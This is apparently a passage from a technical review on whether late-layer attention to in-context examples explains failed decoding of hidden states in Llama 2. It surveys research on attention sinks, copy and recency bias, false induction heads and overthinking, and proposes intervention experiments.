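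If the heading is right, a more serious problem is that the matrices track attention across the decoding layers of a single run, whereas the output got worse as the source layer got later. Let E(s, d) be the share of attention that goes to the examples in decoding layer d when the inserted state came from source layer s. The hypothesis requires E(30, d) to be larger than E(12, d) in at least some decoding layers, but matrices from a single run give E for only one value of s. Even if they showed the share rising from 0.3 in decoding layer 10 to 0.4 in decoding layer 31, the same rise might occur with a state from source layer 12, which decodes into facts about the Joker.

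The most useful row of the attention matrix is the last one in the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Most rows for the decoding prompt belong to tokens inside the examples. A token in the Beatles example will often attend to its neighbours in that example, which has no direct bearing on the answer. Rows from later in the reply are harder to compare because the runs then contain different text. A model that has already written "The Beatles" may well attend to the Beatles example when predicting the next word, so those later weights could be a result of the leakage.

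### Attention changes near the output anyway

Attention patterns differ between the middle and the end of a network even on ordinary text. In most layers, much of the attention goes to tokens that contribute little information, called attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averaged the attention of the 4,096th token over 256 texts and found that the first token often received more than half of it in all but the two lowest layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that sinks dominate from roughly 20% to 85% of a model's depth. After that, starting at about layer 27 in a 32-layer model, many heads switch to sharp local patterns, such as attending to the previous token.

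In Llama 2, the sinks seem to last a little longer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced them to a few very large entries in the hidden states. In Llama-2-7B the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These entries appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, in both the base model and the chat version that Bronzini and colleagues used. In the base model they stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30 and then shrink.

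In the decoding prompt, both of these tokens are in the opening instruction, before any example. The chat template also puts a start-of-text marker between examples, but *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7B such a marker doesn't become a sink when it comes after the first full stop. The concentration on example tokens is therefore probably not an ordinary sink, which favours Bronzini and colleagues' reading.

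Fading attention sinks could still increase attention to the examples indirectly, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose the sinks take 0.8 of a head's attention and the examples take three quarters of the rest, or 0.15. If the sinks' share drops to 0.6 and the head divides the rest in the same proportions, the examples' weight doubles to 0.30. This could happen in the last layers whatever state the researchers insert.

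*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured influence instead of attention weight and also found a strong effect of depth. It used gradients to estimate how much the state at each position and layer affects the next-word prediction. In ten-word passages, the last two words had about 30–40% of the influence in early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern. Part of this result is unavoidable, since the output step uses only the state at the last position. But the result confirms that a trend across the layers of one run is a poor sign of how the model responds to particular content.

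### Weight and influence

Even a proper comparison of two decoding runs could mislead if it used only attention weights. For example, a head might attend to two tokens, a bracket in the Beatles example and the inserted state at "x". The bracket has a small value vector that slightly raises the logit of "Beatles", while the inserted state has a large one that raises the logit of "Joker". The last two columns give each token's attention weight and the resulting change in the word's logit.

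| Token | Effect per unit of weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket in the Beatles example | +0.1 for "Beatles" | 0.6 → +0.06 | 0.9 → +0.09 |
| Inserted state at "x" | +3 for "Joker" | 0.4 → +1.20 | 0.1 → +0.30 |

Between run A and run B, the attention weight on the example rises from 60% to 90%, but "Beatles" gains only 0.03, while "Joker" loses 0.90. The head's main effect is to pass on less of the inserted state, even though a plot of attention weights would look like a move to the example.

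Real sinks are an extreme case of the bracket. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks add nearly the same vector at every position, so they act as a constant. When they fixed the enormous entries at their average values, Llama-2-7B's mean accuracy on five tests stayed at 68.9%. When they set them to zero, it fell to 36.8%. The model depends on these tokens, but hardly on anything specific to the text. (Sinks may not be entirely empty: *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they carry global information that shapes the output.)

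One in-context example can also receive more attention than another but have less effect on the prediction. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave the first Llama 7B and GPT-J four sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and a fifth to classify. Disabling the six heads most important for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When "foo" was the right answer, the "foo" labels received 0.37 of the attention in Llama's "bar" heads and the "bar" labels received 0.20. But when Yu and Ananiadou multiplied each attention weight by its value vector's effect on the prediction, the "bar" labels had about three and a half times as much effect as the "foo" labels.

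The same study also shows that attention weights can drive an answer. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels, the model's answer changed mainly because the weights in these heads changed, while the value vectors showed no consistent trend. However, the weights alone are not enough to establish that attention is driving an answer.

Researchers have argued over this inference since before large language models were common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that a text classifier could make effectively the same prediction with very different attention weights. Even randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little. Serrano and Smith, as summarised in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), removed the most heavily weighted tokens and often had to remove a great many before the classifier changed its decision. They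 acknowledged that the tokens with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

One reply, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), is that the possible sets of weights are practically endless, so several will unsurprisingly give the same prediction. It adds that the model never produces these alternatives and that nobody would have relied on them as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter based their reply, "Attention is not not explanation", on new experiments. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts, they first dropped every dataset on which fixed, uniform weights worked as well as learned ones, because attention can't explain a result that doesn't need it. On the remaining datasets they could still train models with misleading weights, but these weights stayed closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They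 concluded that attention isn't the one true explanation of an output, but that the experiments so far hadn't ruled it out as an explanation.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, go further and argue that the effective part of an attention matrix has a causal role in the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side settled the debate. Still, the main experiments on both sides changed the attention weights, or trained models with different ones, and then looked at the predictions, whereas Bronzini and colleagues only looked at the weights.

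### Could the failure come first?

The model may attend more to the examples because it cannot use the state at "x". The extra attention would then be a result of the failed decoding rather than its cause. Bronzini and colleagues' suggestion about missing facts is close to this view.

On this account, the attention weights need not change. Suppose a middle-layer state adds 3 to the logit of "Joker" while the Beatles example adds 1 to the logit of "Beatles". If a late-layer state adds nothing to "Joker", "Beatles" wins even though attention to the example hasn't changed.

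If the heads do stop attending to "x", the examples automatically gain a little attention. For example, if "x" had 0.05 of a head's attention and the examples had 0.30, spreading the 0.05 proportionally over the other tokens would raise the examples' share to about 0.316. One token can't free up much weight in a prompt this long unless it had an unusually large share, so a slight concentration on the examples is about what one would expect.

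Uninformative input has a similar effect in ordinary few-shot prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, then asked it to classify the string "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive". With no content to judge, the answer depended on the prompt and on the model's general tendencies. They corrected for this bias by dividing each label's probability by the probability it receives for input with no content.

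The Beatles outputs from early source layers also fit the reversed order. When Bronzini and colleagues summed every token of the nouns and verbs in the Bojack Horseman claim, the model, given the layer 4 state, replied that "Hors" isn't a valid term and must be a misspelling of a famous rock band, The Beatles. The model had evidently processed a fragment of "Horseman", failed to recognize it, and used the previous exchange to interpret it. When every token of the claim was included, The Beatles appeared even at layer 0.

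However, attention doesn't always move to the examples when the input is unusable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences from worked examples. Certain heads, called readers, attend to examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. When no label in the prompt occurred more than once, one such head in Qwen3-4B put 0.91 of its attention on the first token and didn't copy any particular label. A similar fallback might explain the stock replies about a stray bracket better than it explains the Beatles text, although the paper tested only short labels, not conversational answers.

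### Why The Beatles?

When an example appears in Llama 2's late-layer outputs, it is nearly always the last of the three. This fits recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat answers from near the end of its prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured it with a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on fact questions such as "Obama was born in", each preceded by four examples. The model repeated an answer from one of the examples in 50.2% of cases, although doing so was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

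| Example | How often the model repeated its answer | How often that was correct | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 points |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 points |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 points |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 points |

These questions had readable subjects, and the model still copied too often. Leakage therefore doesn't require a strange inserted state, though such a state may well make it more likely. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) uses the term "copy bias" for the habit of copying words from examples instead of learning the task.

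Part of recency bias comes from attention. Yu and Ananiadou trace it to position information in the queries and keys, which raises the attention weight on later examples. When they removed this information from the important heads, the weight on near examples fell and the weight on distant ones rose. Accuracy also varied less with the order of the examples, 23% less in Llama and 11% less in GPT-J.

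Gao and Gao found a second part of the mechanism in Qwen3-4B. The reader heads favour recent labels, but about two dozen other heads, the brakes, counteract whichever label came last. With the brakes disabled, the model preferred the last label. A late state could conceivably produce Beatles text by disturbing heads like these, without any head attending more to the Beatles example, but nobody has looked for this in Llama 2.

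Models don't always favour the most recent item. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a finding that ChatGPT mostly favours labels earlier in a list, and Falcon-7B's late outputs imitated the first example rather than the last. Position may explain why Llama 2 writes about The Beatles rather than Berlin, but it doesn't explain why the facts about the claim disappeared.

### The best case for the hypothesis

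Some version of the attention hypothesis must be true of the Beatles outputs, because only attention in the decoding run could have brought in the band's name. The model could then have supplied "Liverpool" from general knowledge.

Attention heads use the examples for the format in successful runs too, but they could use different example tokens in each case. They might attend to the brackets and relation names that define the format when given a middle-layer state, and to "Beatles" and "Liverpool" when given a late-layer state. The total weight on the examples could stay the same, so the change would not be visible in a figure that showed only the total. This version of the hypothesis is quite plausible and would explain why the Robin output at source layer 20 keeps the format but loses the subject.

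But it doesn't explain the stock replies. They quote part of the marker that follows "x", so the heads must have carried information from outside the examples.

### Testing it

Researchers could start by measuring E(s, d) for every source layer at the last position of the decoding prompt, over many claims and separately for each example. If the share is the same for middle and late states, the hypothesis fails in its simple form. If it differs, they still need to find out whether the difference matters.

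The most direct test is to exchange attention weights between two decoding runs. One run receives a middle-layer state and the other receives a late-layer state from the same claim. The prompts are otherwise identical, so every weight in one run has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can force the late run to use the middle run's weights while it keeps its own value vectors, then do the reverse.

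| Intervention | If a shift in attention causes the failure | If the model falls back on the examples because "x" is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Middle run's weights in the late run | facts about the claim return | facts stay missing |
| Late run's weights in the middle run | facts disappear | most facts survive |
| Block the Beatles example | facts about the claim return | another example or a stock reply takes its place |
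| Remove all examples | late states decode better | Beatles text disappears, facts stay missing |

Blocking an example means setting its attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weights zero. Researchers would have to do this at every later position, because "x" and the marker after it could otherwise pick up information about the Beatles and pass it on. The softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens, so a fair control would block an equal number of tokens in the instruction. The model can still follow the format because the other two examples remain unblocked.

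Removing all the examples is simpler but will probably damage the format for middle-layer states too, so the score should depend on the subject of the output. GPT-J's late states yielded fewer facts with no examples in the prompt, so late states in Llama 2 probably would not recover completely.

Reordering the three examples would test whether the most recent one leaks because of its position. If the leaked content always comes from whichever example is last, position determines what leaks, but if content about The Beatles leaks wherever that example appears, the cause is something about the example itself. Replacing the band with an invented one would then help separate copying from general knowledge, because the prompt would be the model's only source of facts about it.

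An even simpler check than inserting a random vector is to insert nothing, let the model process the letter "x" or the string "N/A", and see whether the same Beatles text and stock replies appear.

To find the heads responsible, researchers can calculate how much each one favours "Beatles" over "Joker". For head h, the contribution from position j is

c(h, j) = weight(h, j) × (u · W_O v(h, j)) / ρ

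where v is the value vector, W_O is the head's output matrix, u is the difference between the two words' directions in the unembedding matrix (scaled by the final normalisation's learned gains), and ρ is the size of the final state. For words of several tokens, the first differing token will do. Adding up c over the positions of an example gives that example's direct pull on the answer. Both runs should have the same text up to that point, so researchers could force each reply to begin in the requested format. Gao and Gao used this kind of accounting on Qwen3-4B, adding the contributions of the MLPs and the embedding, and the total matched the model's actual preference to within 0.045 on average, on a natural-log scale.

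The calculation attributes the word to whichever head writes it last, even if another head copied it from the example. In Qwen3-4B, heads in the last six layers wrote most of the answer directly. But when Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty earlier reader heads with those from a run with a different answer, that alone produced about 60% of the change. A large contribution to "Beatles" from the last layers of Llama 2 would therefore not prove that attention in those layers had shifted to the examples.

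Disabling heads one at a time could miss the reader heads. In Qwen3-4B, disabling any single reader head changed the preference for the right label by at most 0.09, whereas disabling twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The result also depends on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao replaced most heads' outputs with averages from unrelated text, the heads they had identified did no better than a random set. For Llama 2, the averages should come from the same decoding prompt with states from other claims.

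## When does late attention to examples override a correct answer?

Researchers have intervened on attention heads in ordinary few-shot runs, where the model reads a normal question after its examples. In some models, late heads turn right answers into wrong ones by copying from the examples. In at least one model, removing the late heads made no difference. Nobody has yet swapped or blocked attention weights in a run that decodes late states.

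### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known attention heads that copy from a prompt. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. They define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They test both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens.

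This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's state, so the state at "Okafor" indicates that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser form of induction head, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, performs most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as accuracy on few-shot tasks.

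Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured few-shot accuracy in 12 models, including Llama 2 7B, after removing either induction heads or the heads that produce function vectors, the task encodings that Nadaf also studied. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads were kept. Removing the function vector heads lowered accuracy sharply. Large models therefore seem to do most few-shot tasks more by inferring the task than by literal copying. Most induction heads are also in the early-middle layers, so they don't by themselves explain copying near the output.

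### Prompts with false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for copying in later layers by giving models examples with wrong labels. They used 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic, plus a toy dataset of objects to sort into plants, sports and animals. They tested eight base models, including Llama-2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. The prompts contained up to 40 examples, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which has a shorter context window.

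| Labels in the prompt | How they were chosen | Accuracy GPT-J lost with 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the true class | – |
| Permuted | each class consistently gets another class's label | 28 points |
| Random | each label drawn at random | 15 points |
| Half correct | half true, half permuted | 12 points |

In two-label tasks, Halawi and colleagues corrected for a model's general preference for one label by counting an answer as right if the true label's probability was above that label's median probability across the dataset.

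GPT-J's accuracy could have fallen because the false labels made its answers more random or because it copied them. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label more often as the number of examples grew. The rate had doubled after 40 examples, so GPT-J was at least partly imitating the examples.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy after every layer. In early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false labels. Beyond some depth, it kept rising with true labels but fell with permuted or random ones. They call this depth the critical layer and locate it where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. It lies between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

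Stopping at an earlier layer therefore helped when the labels were false. In Llama-2-7B, the prediction after layer 19 was more accurate than the final one on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this late drop in accuracy overthinking, and Belrose and colleagues later found it in other models with the tuned lens. The effect varies with the wording of the prompt. When GPT-J was given 15 different prompts for one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers with ten of them and did not with four. The remaining prompt worked poorly even with true labels.

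The critical layers are at or below the middle of these networks, and "late" in this research means any layer after them. In Llama-2-7B, that is about half of the model.

### Which late components do the damage

To find out which parts of the late layers were responsible, Halawi and colleagues removed the attention heads, the MLPs or both from every layer above layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 datasets in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

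| Model and labels | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

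In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads raises accuracy by ten points, as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the MLPs has almost no effect. The late heads therefore cause a net loss of about ten correct answers per hundred inputs. This is the strongest evidence that late attention to examples can override an answer the model could already have given.

But late attention to the examples accounts for less than half of the damage from false labels. Without the layers after layer 16, GPT-J still scores 16 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points lower for the full model.

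GPT-NeoX provides counter-evidence, since removing its late heads lowers accuracy slightly and removing its late layers raises it by less than one standard error. Either late attention is harmless in this model, or the cut-off was too high to include the heads that matter. The second explanation is plausible because Halawi and colleagues place the critical layers of the model's instruction-tuned version at 10 to 13, and the base model has 44 layers. If the base model is similar, the removal left about twenty layers after the critical ones intact. However, stopping the base model after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, including two toy tasks.

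### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that a few heads were copying labels from similar examples. They call a head a false induction head if it passes three tests:

| Test | What the head does |
|---|---|
| Label-attending | attends mainly to the labels of earlier examples |
| Class-sensitive | prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input |
| Label-promoting | makes the labels it attends to more likely |

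For example, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all have the label "sport" in the toy dataset with permuted labels. A head that passes the tests attends to these three labels when the model processes "beet", and pushes the answer towards "sport".

A single score covers the first two tests. For head h, new input x and examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with K possible labels,

PM(h) = Σ weight(x, yᵢ) over examples of x's class − (1/(K − 1)) Σ weight(x, yᵢ) over all other examples

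With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and 0.2 in total on the labels of the others scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. A head that puts 0.2 on the labels of each class scores zero. In the three models for which Halawi and colleagues plot these scores, the scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layers.

To test whether such heads cause the errors, the researchers set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. The researchers had picked these heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads evidently copy labels in many tasks. Removing all the late heads closes about 40% of the gap between the averages in the table above. The two percentages are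 calculated slightly differently, but they suggest that a few heads do most of the late copying in GPT-J.

Results varied considerably around the average. The same ablation closed 31.5% of the gap with random labels but only 15.1% with half-correct ones. With half-correct labels, it slightly widened the gap on one hate speech dataset. Some gaps are also small, so a small change can close a large percentage of them. On a paraphrase dataset, removing five random heads closed 23% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues ran this ablation only on GPT-J, the model in which late heads matter most.

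The third test applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with −0.04 for random heads. This confirms the direction of the effect but usually overstates its size, because the lens's normalisation scales up a single head's small output to the standard length of a whole state.

### Which answer is correct?

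A prompt that consistently labels good reviews "negative" could be read as giving the labels new meanings. On that reading, a model that follows the prompt's labels has understood the task, and "overthinking" is the wrong word. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They also flip the labels of sentiment and topic datasets, but they count the flipped label as the right answer and treat the usual one as a memorised habit.

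Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" to test whether GPT-J simply learns whatever code the prompt defines. With the real words, stopping at an early layer gave better than random accuracy despite the false labels, but with the letters it did not. If the model were only learning a code, the layer-by-layer results should have been the same for both. The early layers thus seem to supply the usual meaning of "positive", which the later layers replace. This shows that two sources of an answer compete, but not which one the user wanted.

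Flipped labels also lower the accuracy of more recent models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On two sets of film reviews, eight flipped examples lowered its accuracy from above 90% to just under 50%, which means it followed the flipped labels about half of the time. One flipped example lowered accuracy on these reviews by only 5 to 10 points, so the effect grows with the number of examples, as it did in GPT-J. Krishna Kumar did not examine the models' internal states, so these results don't show which layers are responsible.

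### One wrong example among several

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), Jiao, Wang and Hu avoid the ambiguity by corrupting only one example. In one task, the model sees equations with a hidden operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and has to apply the same operator to new numbers. In the other, it learns invented words for colours and objects. They tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, with four to eight examples in each prompt.

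One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and losses remained substantial even when it appeared alongside seven correct examples. In the operator task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong used the corrupted example's operator, well above the 50% expected if the model had chosen at random between the two wrong operators.

Without examples, the four models scored 32–42% on the operator task and at most 8% on the invented words. The corrupted example therefore overrides the other examples, whereas a false sentiment label overrides knowledge from training.

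Linear probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator from the early-to-middle layers onward. The logit lens showed almost no probability for either until the late layers, where both rose together. Jiao and colleagues report last-layer probabilities of 0.39 for the correct operator and 0.22 for the corrupted one. The correct operator never led alone at an earlier layer, so stopping early would not have recovered it.

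Jiao and colleagues looked for the responsible heads in two ways. The first score multiplies the attention that a head gives to an example by the head's sensitivity to it, which is

‖o(corrupt) − o(clean)‖ / ‖o(clean)‖

where o is the head's output with that example corrupted or intact. Attention and sensitivity correlated only weakly. Heads with a high product, the "vulnerability heads", sit mostly in early-to-middle layers. The second score measures how much less a head favours the correct operator over the corrupted one after the corruption. The "susceptible heads", which score highest on it, are mostly in late layers.

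The table gives the relative percentage change in accuracy on corrupted prompts after masking 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind. The stated uncertainties for the two kinds of identified head are mostly around 1.5, and a little under 1 for Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
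| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

The paper's abstract mentions improvements of over 10%, but only two of the 24 results for identified heads reach that level. In the two larger models, masking late heads improved accuracy by 2% at most. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 80% would rise to less than 82%. The effect is more convincing because masking ten random heads consistently lowered accuracy.

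The late heads also depend on the earlier ones. When Jiao and colleagues masked vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B, the strongest susceptible heads leaned less towards the corrupted operator. So part of the apparent failure of late attention is a response to information from earlier heads. Gao and Gao found a similar dependence in the same model.

### Copying from correct examples

False examples are not necessary for copying. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, gave models word lists such as

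New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →

where the number counts the vowels. The right answer is 3, but a model may write 1 or 2. They define copying bias as giving a wrong answer that is the answer to one of the examples. The definition is useful only if there are many possible answers. In a sentiment task whose examples include both labels, every wrong label would count as copied.

In three small models, most errors on tasks such as forming plurals were copies of this kind. Ali and colleagues traced them to individual neurons with a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Removing a small percentage of the neurons in one layer, chosen using the vowel task, improved accuracy on many other tasks. The method also worked on Mamba, a type of model that carries information forward without attention heads. So a copied answer doesn't prove that attention heads are at fault,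 even though in a transformer some head must have moved the information from earlier in the prompt.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent test of whether attention to an example causes copying. Its prompts define endings for invented words. If "big" takes "-or", "one" takes "-um" and "many" takes "-nak", then "big many wug" becomes "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the closest example in the prompt, "big one zud = zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um" instead. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied ending, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and the newer, much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

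Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to the misleading ending. Before the block, Pythia-2.8B favoured the copied form by 2.1 on a natural-log scale, or odds of about 8 to 1. With the ending blocked, it favoured the correct form by 2.6, or about 13 to 1. Attention to one example can therefore decide between two candidate answers. Silencing the five heads that most favoured copying had a much weaker effect, and the model still preferred the copied form. Copying in these models is not mainly due to a few heads, unlike in GPT-J in the false-label experiments.

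Preventing a model from copying brings out the right answer only if the model can produce that answer, which is harder than choosing between two candidates. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty that reduced ten copying heads' attention on the misleading ending to nearly zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

The tendency to copy also depends on training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with examples similar to the query leads to more blind copying than fine-tuning with contrasting ones. Wen and colleagues found that the tendency can also change abruptly during ordinary training. They gave OLMo3-32B subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 in order, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4 instead of 8. On such problems the model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19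 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its accuracy on standard tests stayed stable. How strongly a released model copies may therefore depend partly on exactly when its training stopped.

### From labels to decoded states

In Llama-2-7B, the base version of the chat model that Bronzini and colleagues used, false labels lowered accuracy after layer 19. Heads in the upper half of this network can evidently replace a readable answer with content from the examples. The Robin result measures something different, although it also involves layer 19, which was the last source layer to yield facts about the comic. The layers that Halawi and colleagues studied belong to the run that reads the examples, so they correspond to decoding layers.

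False induction heads also need a readable query, because they match the new input to examples of the same class and copy those labels. They can't do this if the late state at "x" is unreadable. If it is readable, they should favour the most similar example, which for a claim about a murder in a comic book is surely *Hamlet* rather than The Beatles. The examples in the decoding prompt were also correctly labelled, so any information the model picked up from them would be irrelevant rather than false.

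The output also differs. Halawi and colleagues compared the probabilities of a few fixed labels, so their results could not show a loss of format. The decoded text most like copying bias came from source layer 20 of the Robin claim, where the model repeated the Beatles facts in perfect format. None of these experiments produced anything like the loose text and stock replies from later layers.

The logit lens could show whether the decoding run follows the pattern that Halawi and colleagues found. If it does, "Joker" will lead in the middle decoding layers when the model is about to write its first fact, and "Beatles" will overtake it in later layers. If "Joker" doesn't lead in any decoding layer, late attention has no correct answer to override.

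## In which layers does a model need to attend to its examples?

When Halawi and colleagues removed all of GPT-J's attention heads above layer 16, its accuracy on prompts with correct labels fell by only one percentage point. The model had apparently extracted most of the information it needed from the examples by that layer. Other researchers have looked for this depth directly by blocking attention to the examples layer by layer.

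### Hiding the examples from a given layer upward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, gave models five worked translations between English and French, then a new sentence. The markers "Q:" and "A:" separated sentences from translations, so the model had to work out the task from the examples or, in some prompts, an instruction. The researchers blocked attention to the examples from one layer upward, repeating this for every starting layer. They scored the translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and short phrases match a reference translation.

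Blocking attention to the examples from layer 14 onward means the new sentence's positions can attend to them only in the first 13 layers. If the model still translates the sentence well, those layers had already extracted the task.

When the block started in the low layers, scores stayed near zero. In the middle layers, starting it higher raised scores steeply. Sia and colleagues reported jumps of over 20 BLEU points in the paper's first version, which covered only translation, and of more than 80% of a model's best score in the final version. Scores then levelled off well before the last layer. The 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B stopped needing the examples at about layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English. Its instruction-tuned version was no different, and in two smaller models the number of examples hardly changed where the plateau began.

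The late layers still needed to attend to the sentence being translated. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the whole input, so that Llama 2 7B could attend only to its own output, its score never returned to normal, no matter how late the block started. They also switched off attention in one layer at a time. This hurt Llama's translations most around layers 15 to 18, close to where the steep gains had occurred, and much less near the end.

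On programming problems, the 3-billion-parameter code model StarCoder2 reached its plateau at layer 19 of 30. Llama 2, which was bad at these problems, improved only gradually as the block moved up.

The plateau is consistent with a model using its examples throughout generation. The model processes every new output token from the first layer up, so it can attend to the examples again in the lower layers. A decoding run that produces a long list of facts could therefore recover the format from the examples at each token without attending to them in the later layers.

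### Disturbing all the earlier positions

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) interfered with every position before the current one, including the question. They tested four 32-layer models, among them Llama 2 7B. In one task, the model had to name a country's capital after a single worked example.

| Change to the earlier positions | Capitals | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
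| Freeze their states at one layer's values | harmless in the top 50% of layers | Mistral 7B on reading comprehension recovered only at layer 30 |
| Replace their states with random vectors of the same length | harmless in the top 30% | arithmetic tolerated this only in the top 10%; Llama 2 and Mistral wrote worse news summaries |
| Skip the attention blocks altogether | similar to random vectors | arithmetic fell to chance wherever the skipping began |

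In the arithmetic tests, the model had to keep attending to earlier tokens through to the last layer, but freezing those tokens' states from layer 16 onward did no harm. It therefore needed late attention to the digits, but not late updates to their states.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state at "Italy" in a question about Italy's capital with the state at "France" from another prompt. In the lower part of the network, this changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the answer was still "Rome". The top third of a 32-layer model starts at about layer 21, and Bronzini and colleagues' decoding of facts from Llama 2 began to fail between layers 20 and 24. So the facts became hard to decode at roughly the depth where later positions no longer depended on them. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found by skipping layers.

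### Where the important heads look

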